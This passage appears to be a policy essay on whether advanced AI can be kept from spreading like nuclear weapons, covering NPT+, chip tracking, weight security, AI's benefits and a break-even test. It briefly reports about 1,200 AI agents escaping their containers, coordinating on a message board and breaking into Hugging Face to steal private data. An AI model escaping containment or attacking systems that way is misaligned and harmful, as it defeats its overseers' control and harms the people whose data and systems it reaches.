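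Governments can sometimes reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, and IAEA inspectors could then account for the uranium. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why nobody could do the same for model weights. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves further copies along the way. A government that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival, and even if it had shared the weights with only a few partners, it could not confirm that none of them had passed the file on. Releasing weights is therefore irreversible, while a government that withholds them can still release them later. This is the best-supported part of the case for preventing acquisition, but it applies only to weights, because a provider that offers a model as a service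 can close a user's account.

Punishment works poorly with advanced AI. Rival states often keep their promises to each other because they expect retaliation if they break them, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation involving advanced AI could make the violator too powerful for anyone to retaliate. Terrorists and criminals may not fear retaliation at all. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues on these grounds that a ban on AI systems built to carry out cyberattacks would not affect the actors most willing to take risks, rogue states and cybercriminals. But the paper also notes that such systems are much simpler to develop than nuclear weapons, so a non-state group might one day build its own. It therefore recommends combining non-proliferation with faster investment in defence.

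Denying states advanced AI might be possible because the chips it needs depend on very few suppliers. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the machines that print the most advanced chips come only from ASML, fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes when shipped, and need mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Barnett adds that a handful of suppliers make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that new ways of manufacturing chips have historically taken decades to mature. He considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold, which is a reason to start early. Algorithms and data are harder to restrict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that securing them would delay a forbidden project at first but would give no lasting assurance that it had stopped.

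This is a stronger argument against giving a dangerous model to a gang than against giving it to Brazil. Extending the argument to governments requires a further claim, for example that more governments would use the model against their neighbours, guard it badly or join a race to build a better one.

### NPT+: a club, rules for its members and compensation for everyone else

Emery-Xu and colleagues make that extension. Their proposal, NPT+, would confine an advanced technology to a small club of major powers, and it has three components:

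- a non-proliferation regime that limits development to a few actors
- agreements or norms on how those actors use the technology
- economic development help for those who go without it

Under such a regime, the United States and China could keep building data centres and training models, while Brazil could not acquire the means to build comparable ones. Brazil's electricity company might still use the flaw-finding model, because the proposal allows broad access through APIs.

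The non-proliferation component does not have to be a treaty. The United States imposed its chip controls alone, by exploiting other countries' dependence on American chip-design software. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their exports of weapons and related goods without a binding agreement. A treaty is harder to negotiate, but breaking one damages a state's reputation. A treaty can also place duties on states outside the club, as the NPT does.

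Much of the appeal of NPT+ is that it mainly requires governments to track goods that move between countries. A limit on development would instead require someone to check what the major powers do inside their own data centres, including military ones. States have good reason to refuse, particularly where AI and cyber weapons overlap, because an opponent who learns which flaw a cyber weapon exploits can repair it. Listing cyber weapons therefore ruins them, whereas missiles remain as useful after they are counted. A small club would also have few suspects if something leaked. Its members might need to show one another only their military doctrines, meaning how they intend to use AI, and could keep their capabilities secret.

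Major powers may also accept NPT+ out of self-interest, because it protects their lead. They would have less to fear from cheating, too. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, a tenth nuclear-armed state would upset the balance of power much less than the first did. But if a major power obeyed a limit on its own development, it could discover that its main rival had not.

Some researchers find no clear case since 1868 in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The superpowers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles restricted defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look viable. Barnett is more hopeful about inspection, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear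 sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But START reduced arsenals that were already larger than either side needed, rather than stopping either side from developing a weapon it lacked.

NPT+ faces three obstacles that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider common to all non-proliferation regimes. One is that export controls erode. States outside the club suffer economically and protest, while companies inside it want to sell to them. Both push harder for looser controls when the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, for example, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee through which Western governments had strictly controlled exports to the communist bloc.

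Major powers may also shirk enforcement, because they like to supply their friends and overlook their violations. In 2008, for example, nuclear suppliers exempted India, a valued partner, from their rules. Enforcement also takes continual effort. The NPT worked because the superpowers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. A government that no longer trusts this protection may want the technology for itself, and Emery-Xu et al. name Ukraine as a state that might.

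The third obstacle is monitoring. The spread of AI is probably harder to observe than the spread of nuclear technology, with the important exception of chips. Governments could keep a ledger of every advanced chip or attach location trackers. But Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips.

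### Three questions that decide whether NPT+ is desirable

Whether NPT+ would be worth having depends, for Emery-Xu and colleagues, on three things that nobody yet knows.

States outside the club will tolerate the regime only if they can enjoy AI's benefits without receiving the technology or its most dangerous inputs. To make this possible, Barnett suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and renting them computing power instead. A hospital in São Paulo could then use AI while the hardware stayed in a few large data centres that governments can monitor. But Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would be difficult or impossible to construct if the chips that keep a national economy running are also good enough for advanced AI, because restricting them would harm excluded states so much.

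The next unknown is whether AI will help people create technologies that can cause mass destruction and can't be defended against. If it does, it is probably essential that only a few actors have those technologies, especially if a small group or one person could use them. NPT+ would then be a necessary part of any regime. If AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers, the argument for exclusion is much weaker, because excluded states would be less well protected.

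Finally, the holders' incentive to take dangerous risks may level off as AI improves, as it did for nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a first strike, one more warhead was worth little, so they could agree to have fewer. The same might happen with AI if developers learned to make some class of systems reliably do what they intend, and less reliable systems were only slightly more capable. NPT+ could then be enough to keep the world safe. But if a riskier system always offers a real advantage, limiting the number of holders only postpones disaster.

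Some evidence from 2026 suggests that competition makes it harder for AI developers to pause. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It later acknowledged that the pause had hurt its competitive position and called for common standards so that careful developers do not fall behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The company did pause, so the incentive to continue can be resisted, but it evidently still exists. One company's experience is also weak evidence of how two governments would behave in a military race.

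In 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues rated NPT+ as the most feasible multilateral regime to set up, but concluded that it was too soon to choose between it, verified limits on development, and an international monopoly, in which a single body would control cutting-edge AI. They recommended measures that would help in all three cases, such as hardware that tracks chips and identity checks on buyers. Trager, one of those colleagues, has since shifted his emphasis. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in Greek, he sees little hope at present that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes a new international body to set standards, modelled partly on those in finance. In 2024 he and his co-authors had considered such standards valuable for civilian AI but insufficient to stop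 a military race.

### Keeping chips and models from rogue actors

The non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* has a narrower target than NPT+, namely rogue actors, meaning "terrorist groups and small pariah states". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang leave rivalry between great powers to deterrence, through threats of sabotage that could range from corrupting a training run to attacking a data centre. They do not ask the United States to keep China from having capable AI, and advise superpowers to compete over chip production and drones rather than try to be the only state with it. The two parts of the strategy support each other. Threats of sabotage deter only governments that weigh the consequences, so large stocks of chips in reckless hands would undermine deterrence.

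Their first line of defence is compute security, meaning that governments reliably know where advanced chips are. Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer, and buyers with a good record could get exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, watch them through tamper-evident cameras and confirm that owners destroy chips they declare obsolete. A chip can also establish its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country, by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known points. It could shut down if it crossed a forbidden border or did not receive a regular authorisation code. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that these chip features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

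Information security protects a model's weights and the research behind them. AI companies would give access only to staff who need it, governments would help vet employees and share intelligence about hackers, and states would agree not to release models as skilled as expert virologists. These measures need only stop a well-funded terrorist group or an employee who leaks weights out of conviction, because Hendrycks and his co-authors do not try to keep secrets from a superpower.

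AI security covers models that the public can use. Developers would add mechanisms that interrupt a model when its internal processing relates to weapons, in addition to the refusals and filters of a vetted service. A virologist with a legitimate purpose could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause great harm. AI security is closer to a use control than to non-proliferation, since it governs what customers may do with a model they already have access to.

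*Superintelligence Strategy* justifies tracking chips by citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to think that a group without many chips cannot build a frontier model, but it might still be able to use one. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Protecting the weights therefore matters more against terrorists than tracking chips does, and neither measure works once the weights are published.

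Pariah states can afford more chips than a gang can, so chip tracking is more likely to hamper them. But someone has to decide which states are pariahs. Nuclear suppliers' treatment of India and Iran suggests that states' alliances, as well as their conduct, would influence the decision.

### What the holders do with it

Denying advanced AI to other states, such as Brazil, does not restrain the United States or China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between those two carries three dangers: the other side may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are. War could come even if neither side planned it. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both might expect to win. Either might also fear that AI would soon let the other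 find its submarines and destroy its ability to retaliate. A leader who believed this was possible could be quick to strike in a crisis, even if, as some analysts think, countermeasures would prevent it.

Accidents can also begin with the most advanced developers. Trager recounts that in 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped the digital containers meant to confine them. The agents used a message board to plan an attack on Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models, and some broke in and stole private information. A non-proliferation regime would still let OpenAI keep its models.

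Other governments may see a state as a threat merely because it alone has advanced AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how they would react if the United States acquired AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work well before anyone else. They might fear that the United States would use this AI to threaten their countries' survival, even if nobody knew whether AI could confer that much power.

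*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates four possible futures by how much danger each involves, and its ratings show what denial may trade away.

| Future | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries jointly build the ability to halt AI development, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US government project seeks control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
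| Governments regulate lightly, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals restrain each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A regime is not necessarily safe just because it carries a low risk of misuse by outsiders. In the table, a US project has a lower risk of misuse than light regulation, because fewer people would get the technology. But it has a higher risk of war and of a lasting harmful regime, and the risk of losing control remains high. These ratings come from two researchers who favour a halt, and are based on their own analysis. They also may not apply to NPT+, which differs from a US project by allowing more than one holder and adding norms for how holders behave.

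The simplest reply from advocates of non-proliferation is that a measure can be worth taking even if it removes only one danger. In the illustration above, reducing the number of holders from ten to two cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from nearly 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, though the two remaining holders would still have an 18 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that NPT+ is insufficient if competition inside the club stays dangerous, but they expect norms of use to be easier to establish among a few holders than among many.

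Others also want to restrain the states that already have advanced AI. Barnett describes a regime in which no state, including the United States and China, could train models using more than a set amount of computing power. He opposes the spread of chips partly because it would make such a regime impossible later. But an early lead might also be hard to reverse, and if the leading states never agreed to limits on themselves, the others would have given up the technology for nothing.

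### Those left outside

NPT+ would divide the world into states that have the technology and states that do not, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that there is "probably no way to avoid" this. They reply that the cost of frontier AI already makes small countries depend on large ones. They would soften the division by guaranteeing excluded states the economic benefits of AI, much as the IAEA helps states without nuclear weapons to use nuclear technology. This reply is only partly convincing. A state that cannot afford frontier AI today may be able to acquire it in ten years, unless a treaty forbids it. A state that depends on a foreign service can also lose access overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026.

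Some proposals would exclude states because they refuse to join, rather than because they developed AI late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty in which every party, including the most powerful, promises not to develop AI that far surpasses people. Only parties could own chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to such AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar idea, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which participating states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI broadly and restrict essential inputs to states that stay out. Under either scheme, Brazil could end its exclusion by joining, whereas nothing it did could make it a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The difficulty is getting the strongest states to accept the same restraint as the others,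 for which Emery-Xu and colleagues find no precedent.

Exclusion could also make AI more dangerous. A state with little computing power and serious enemies may decide that it cannot spare the time and resources needed to make a system safe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call the "safety tax". It might skip tests, conceal accidents or deploy a system it does not understand. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that a regime that reduces access without fully preventing it can do more harm than good. Their support for this is theoretical work on technology races rather than cases of AI programmes, so it shows that the danger is plausible but not how common it would be.

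Their own answer is partly that a big enough lead discourages others from entering the race, because a government with no realistic chance of catching up gains little by cutting corners. They also cite work by Stafford and Trager suggesting that formal guarantees to share the benefits can persuade weaker states to drop out. Both answers suit a government that wants AI mainly for its economy. A government that wants AI because it fears a neighbour may also need a promise of protection, and Emery-Xu and his co-authors acknowledge that security guarantees may have to accompany economic transfers. American guarantees helped persuade Japan and South Korea to forgo nuclear weapons. A guarantee against AI-assisted attack would be harder to trust if the victim could not prove who had attacked it.

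## Do AI's beneficial uses set it apart from weapons?

A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still run its hospitals, farms and factories as well as before. If it had to give up advanced AI, all of them might suffer. Many critics of denial rest their case on this difference. Step by step, they argue as follows:

1. A nuclear bomb is useful almost only for destroying things or threatening to.
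2. Denying a state the bomb therefore costs its people little.
3. AI is useful in medicine, science, education and production.
4. Denying a state AI therefore costs its people a great deal.
5. A regime should not impose a large cost on people who have done no harm if it can prevent the harm in another way.
6. Prohibiting harmful uses would prevent enough of the harm.
7. A regime should therefore prohibit harmful uses and leave possession alone.

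Step 5 is a moral claim, while steps 1 to 4 and step 6 are factual. Jaswant Singh would have rejected step 2, since he thought India needed a bomb to deter China. Someone who cares only about total gains and losses could reject step 5, because it wouldn't matter to them who bears the losses. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, defend something close to step 5. They object that limits on what AI companies may release fall on toolmakers and the public instead of on the few people who misuse the tools. They don't rule out such limits, but they want a stronger justification when a limit rests on predicted harm or when a less restrictive remedy exists.

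The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) relies on the same contrast in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, though he is arguing against a US government takeover of AI companies rather than about treaties. He writes that a nuclear bomb "does one thing", whereas AI is more like industrialisation. Industry made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, and societies banned or regulated those weapons without taking control of every factory. Patel would likewise ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks. But he also lists nuclear weapons among industry's products, and states control those by limiting who may have them.

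### Horowitz and Kahn's three differences

In their AI Frontiers commentary of June 2025, Horowitz and Kahn reject non-proliferation as a model for AI. They were responding to people such as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had held up the IAEA as a guide. The first of three differences they see between AI and nuclear technology is that AI has a wider range of uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are the nuclear application that matters most in world politics. They think most uses of AI will probably be commercial, or military tools that are not weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions.

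Horowitz and Kahn take seriously the worry that AI could help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction, though they are unsure whether the danger is real or hypothetical. They add that having more physicists with doctorates would also help a country get such weapons, yet nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. This comparison is not very reassuring, because a doctorate takes years and produces one physicist, who may refuse to help a terrorist. Someone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run as many copies as the available chips allow.

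Horowitz and Kahn's next difference is excludability, meaning how far someone can keep others from getting a resource. They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium and plutonium, but smugglers have taken advanced NVIDIA chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly substitute for chips. Excludability affects whether denial can work, and would matter just as much if AI had no beneficial uses.

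Finally, nuclear weapons have all-or-nothing value. Even an old, crude bomb changes how other governments treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn see the Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much it matters whether a country has the bomb. AI's value instead rises gradually with its performance, like that of machine guns or combustion engines.

This last point partly weakens the argument from benefits. If a slightly better model is only slightly more useful, a hospital in São Paulo loses little by having to use last year's model. AI's value also isn't gradual for everyone, since a criminal may need only a fixed level of capability, as Toner argues.

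Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, could give its creator a lasting advantage, and that AI would then have all-or-nothing value too. But they call the concept ambiguous and unproven, and point out that AI is strategically valuable well before that stage. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* takes the possibility more seriously. It describes a superintelligence that could defeat any enemy's cyber defences and disable its military command, but could also speed up science and enormously raise industrial output. If such a system is possible, it would be both the most dangerous AI to let spread and the AI that people would lose the most by being denied.

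Instead of an IAEA for AI, Horowitz and Kahn want to upgrade the institutions that already govern the areas where people use AI, from bank loans to the testing of weapons. Their models include:

- the US Food and Drug Administration
- the International Civil Aviation Organization
- the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards
- the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea

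The Food and Drug Administration keeps a new drug off the market until the maker shows that it is safe and effective, and patients can get many drugs only on prescription. It therefore fits poorly among bodies that coordinate the use of things already widely available. A similar agency for AI could keep a flaw-finding model from the public until its developer had passed a test, which would limit acquisition as well as use.

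Others accept that AI is a general-purpose technology but draw a very different conclusion. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, argues that governments should stop thinking in terms of counting and capping AI, because it is not a class of weapons. It sees AI as an industrial competition over computing power, chip factories and talent, and warns that a general slowdown would help China catch up. OpenAI observes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For a government that believes this, AI's usefulness is itself a reason to deny it to rivals.

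### What people have measured and what they expect

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots in March 2026. They offered each person a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50, though half would accept about $11. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, the average comes to $172 billion a year. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the total had reached $183 billion by July because there were more users, although the value each placed on the tools had fallen slightly.

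These offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they would really lose something. On the other hand, 12 per cent of users refused even $500, and the calculation ignores anything they would have wanted above that. It also leaves out effects on other people, such as faster scientific discovery or the loss of expertise. The figure does not transfer easily to poorer countries. A nurse in Kenya might accept less money than a nurse in Ohio to give up a tool that does more for her patients, because she earns less.

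Italy provides a rare test of denying people access to AI, because its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the productivity of affected software developers fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban. The true effect may have been larger, because some Italians got around the ban with virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. But Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the effect varied with experience. Experienced Italian programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly wrote more and better code without ChatGPT. The model of early 2023 was far weaker than today's, so neither study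 is good evidence of how much harm a ban would do now.

Researchers have run large randomised trials of AI in medicine. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Clinical officers treat patients after a three-year diploma, often with no doctor to consult. Officers with the model had about 1.7 times the odds of recording a diagnosis and treatment plan that expert reviewers judged appropriate. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of cases with the model and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but this difference could plausibly be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues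 conclude that any benefit to patients within two weeks is probably modest.

The model can also do harm. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. They found actively harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of consultations, and more than half of it ended up in the final notes. In 8.0 per cent of consultations, clinicians using the tool fully removed a risk that was present in their first notes.

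Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of a benefit in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to breast screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were also slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but chance could explain that difference. However, this software only reads breast scans, so a treaty that restricted frontier models could exempt it.

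The largest claims about AI's benefits are still forecasts. Patel expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce in business, government and the armed forces within 20 years. If he is right, a state without AI would fall about as far behind as one that missed industrialisation. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slower change, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators before a new capability affects the economy. Negotiators cannot ignore such forecasts, since a treaty may last for decades, but a forecast of enormous benefits doesn't show how much a state would lose this year if it were denied AI.

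The measurements support the claim that Americans would already lose a good deal if they had no chatbots. They don't show how much people would lose if they had only last year's models, which is closer to what a limit on frontier AI would mean. They also cover medicine and programming much better than science or education.

### A break-even test

Suppose that denying a state advanced AI costs its people $5 billion a year in lost benefits, and that a catastrophic misuse would cost the world $1 trillion. These figures are invented. Denial breaks even when the harm it prevents in an average year equals the benefits it gives up:

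reduction in the yearly chance of misuse × cost of misuse = benefits lost each year

Dividing $5 billion by $1 trillion gives 0.005, so denial has to reduce the yearly chance of misuse by 0.5 percentage points, for example from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The table shows how this threshold changes with the two figures.

| Benefits lost each year | If misuse costs $100 billion | If misuse costs $1 trillion | If misuse costs $10 trillion |
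|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| $5 billion | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| $50 billion | 50 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| $200 billion | Impossible | 20 points | 2 points |

The greater the benefits a state loses when it is denied AI, the more denial must reduce the risk of misuse to be justified, and the two rise in proportion. If a state loses $200 billion a year and misuse would cost $100 billion, denial costs more than it saves even if it prevents a certain catastrophe every year. But if misuse would cost $10 trillion, denial is worthwhile provided that it reduces the annual chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. The benefits of AI therefore make denial harder to justify without ruling it out. The same calculation applies to a bomb, except that the benefits lost are close to zero.

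The chance of misuse is hard to estimate. Reducing the annual chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points would prevent one every 200 years on average, and no record is long enough to detect that. Two governments could agree on every benefit in the table and still disagree about denial because one guesses that it would reduce the annual chance by 0.1 points and the other guesses 2.

Even if denial passes this test, another policy may be better. Suppose that the yearly chance of a $1 trillion misuse is 0.8 per cent if anyone can have the model. Denial reduces it to 0.1 per cent and costs $5 billion in lost benefits. A service that vets its customers reduces it to 0.3 per cent and costs $1 billion, because a few legitimate customers fail the checks. Denial prevents $7 billion of expected harm for a net gain of $2 billion, while the service prevents $5 billion for a net gain of $4 billion.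 If the misuse would cost $10 trillion, denial is the better choice, because its extra 0.2-point reduction in risk is then worth $20 billion and adds only $4 billion in costs.

Even if a restriction's total benefits exceed its total harms, it may look unfair to people in the excluded state, who lose the benefits of AI while the whole world gains safety. Comparing totals also fails for risks such as human extinction. If no sum of money is large enough to represent the loss, then any reduction in its probability, however tiny or speculative, would seem to justify any restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of intervention where they would stop, for instance whether they would also restrict where AI researchers can travel.

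### Nuclear power and chemistry are useful too

Comparing AI with a bomb skews the argument, because a bomb is a product and AI is a technology. It would be fairer to compare the bomb with an AI system built to attack power grids, or AI with nuclear technology as a whole, which also generates electricity and treats cancer. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) notes that the IAEA's statute directs the agency to promote nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity while keeping it from military use as far as possible. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also protects peaceful nuclear energy. So states have denied one another the bomb for more than half a century despite nuclear technology's beneficial uses.

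Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reply that this was possible because a fairly clear line separates peaceful and military nuclear work. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so suppliers can withhold those processes without denying it electricity. They overstate the line's clarity when they write that the two processes have no peaceful purpose, since France extracts plutonium from used fuel to make new fuel. But they are right that AI has no line as clear. A system that writes mass emails for a business will also write them for a propaganda campaign.

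Chemistry is a closer parallel to AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves chlorine in civilian hands but limits plants that make chemicals with almost no peaceful use. An AI regime could likewise leave general-purpose models alone and restrict systems trained only to attack. This would address much of the concern about lost benefits while still limiting acquisition, but it would do little about a general-purpose model that is as useful for attacks as a specialised one.

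Governments may also struggle to judge in advance which technologies people need. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. The case shows that governments can underestimate a technology's benefits, but it is a weaker guide to dangerous AI, because encryption could hide a plot without helping anyone design the weapon.

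*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz's review of 43 works, finds that researchers often use nuclear history to learn what to avoid. This is another reason to keep the comparison, since such lessons don't require AI to resemble a bomb. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make US dominance permanent. A rival could object to a ban on acquiring AI for the same reason, and also because it would lose AI's benefits.

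### The same skill can cure and attack

A model that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, as Klyman and Piliero point out and as the search by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals suggested. If the same skill serves both purposes, AI's usefulness is not evidence that it is safe. Better models may bring both larger benefits and larger dangers, which would raise both figures in the break-even test. The two uses are hard to tell apart, so a rule against harmful uses may not catch the terrorist in time.

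Kapoor and Narayanan reply that society can often intervene at a later stage. Someone with a design for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials, whether or not the customer used AI. These measures would let cancer researchers keep using the best models, and they would also help against a terrorist who had learned biology at university.

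Kapoor and Narayanan also draw on the history of software security. For years, programmers have had free tools that find flaws at a scale no human can match. Some feed a program many unusual inputs to see which ones make it crash. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and repaired many flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore doubt that AI's ability to find flaws calls for extraordinary restrictions.

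Kapoor and Narayanan's own account shows the limits of this reply. They write that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and they expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They admit that governments have done little so far to help such places defend themselves, and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. The reply is strongest where an attacker must still get through a later step that someone already guards, such as buying DNA, and much weaker for an electricity company whose substations run on software that nobody maintains.

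### Benefits without possession

People who argue from AI's benefits also tend to overlook the difference between having AI and using it. Most people who benefit from AI have neither chips nor weights. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people mostly use through a company's service, so a ban on sharing frontier weights could leave nearly all of the $172 billion intact. In the Kenyan trial, clinics used the model through an online record system, at an average cost of four cents per patient. A regime that withheld weights from Kenya but allowed such services would not have affected those patients' care.

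For a country that only rents AI, the benefits of using it may far outweigh the profits missed by not selling it, as long as prices stay low. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from these tools at about $14 billion in 2025, far less than the value that American users alone said they received. They cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators captured only about 3 per cent of the social returns from major technologies in the late twentieth century. Prices may rise, however, particularly if a treaty leaves only a few approved suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds AI companies' revenue rising at historically fast rates, alongside record infrastructure spending, which the companies will have to recover from customers.

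A service can also fit local needs, although Agweyu and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on data from rich countries may suit poorer ones badly. In the 2024 review of Kenyan records, the model's advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99 per cent of cases. Clinics evidently didn't need to own a model to get locally appropriate advice, though this may not hold for languages with little written text or for equipment the developer has never seen.

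Dependence is the more serious difficulty. Patel says that if he ran the US military, he would probably refuse to rely on a private company that could switch off its service after a dispute over how the military used it, because the company would have a "kill switch". A foreign health ministry has more reason to worry than the Pentagon. It has less bargaining power, and it faces the supplier's government as well as the supplier, as Anthropic's customers abroad learned in June 2026. The value of a service to such a ministry depends on how likely it is to continue. If a hospital network would save $100 million a year with a rented model but lose $1 billion reorganising in a hurry after a cut-off, a 10 per cent chance of a cut-off each year would cancel the savings on average.

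Open-weight models reduce this risk. A ministry could use the best foreign service in normal times and keep an older open-weight model on its own computers in case it loses access. The backup might still handle most of the work even if it were a year behind. But the ministry could have it only if the regime allowed models that capable to circulate.

Offering a model through an API instead of releasing its weights doesn't remove the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that truly enforcing non-proliferation would require limits on API access to capable models as well as on open weights, because a criminal can rent a model too. Checks that keep out criminals may also keep out some legitimate customers, so how much of the benefit remains depends on how accurate the checks are. For example, an electricity company asking how to break into a substation has to prove that it owns the substation, while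 a clinic asking about a child's fever is easy to approve.

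## Can the spread of an AI capability be prevented or only delayed?

The break-even test assumed that denial reduces the risk of misuse by the same amount every year. In April 2025 Toner argued that denial becomes less effective each year, because developers need fewer and fewer resources to reach a given level of capability. If she is right, governments can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it, and much depends on how people use the extra time.

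### Why denial gets harder every year

Toner starts from two opposing trends in the cost of training AI. The best model costs more to train each year, because developers use more computing power to beat the previous best. But once someone has reached a level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly, as chips improve and researchers find ways to train with fewer of them. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

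A government concerned about who will build the most powerful AI system can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Keeping a particular capability from extortion gangs, such as the ability to break into electrical substations, gets harder over time. Only a handful of companies have the capability when it first appears. A few years later, officials would have to watch every university with a cluster, then every small business that rents chips, and eventually anyone with a good computer.

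Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first, inspectors could track the large stocks and the advanced plants. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. They would intrude on more people each year and still miss more bombs. In the real world, gas centrifuges have made enrichment easier, but not nearly to this extent.

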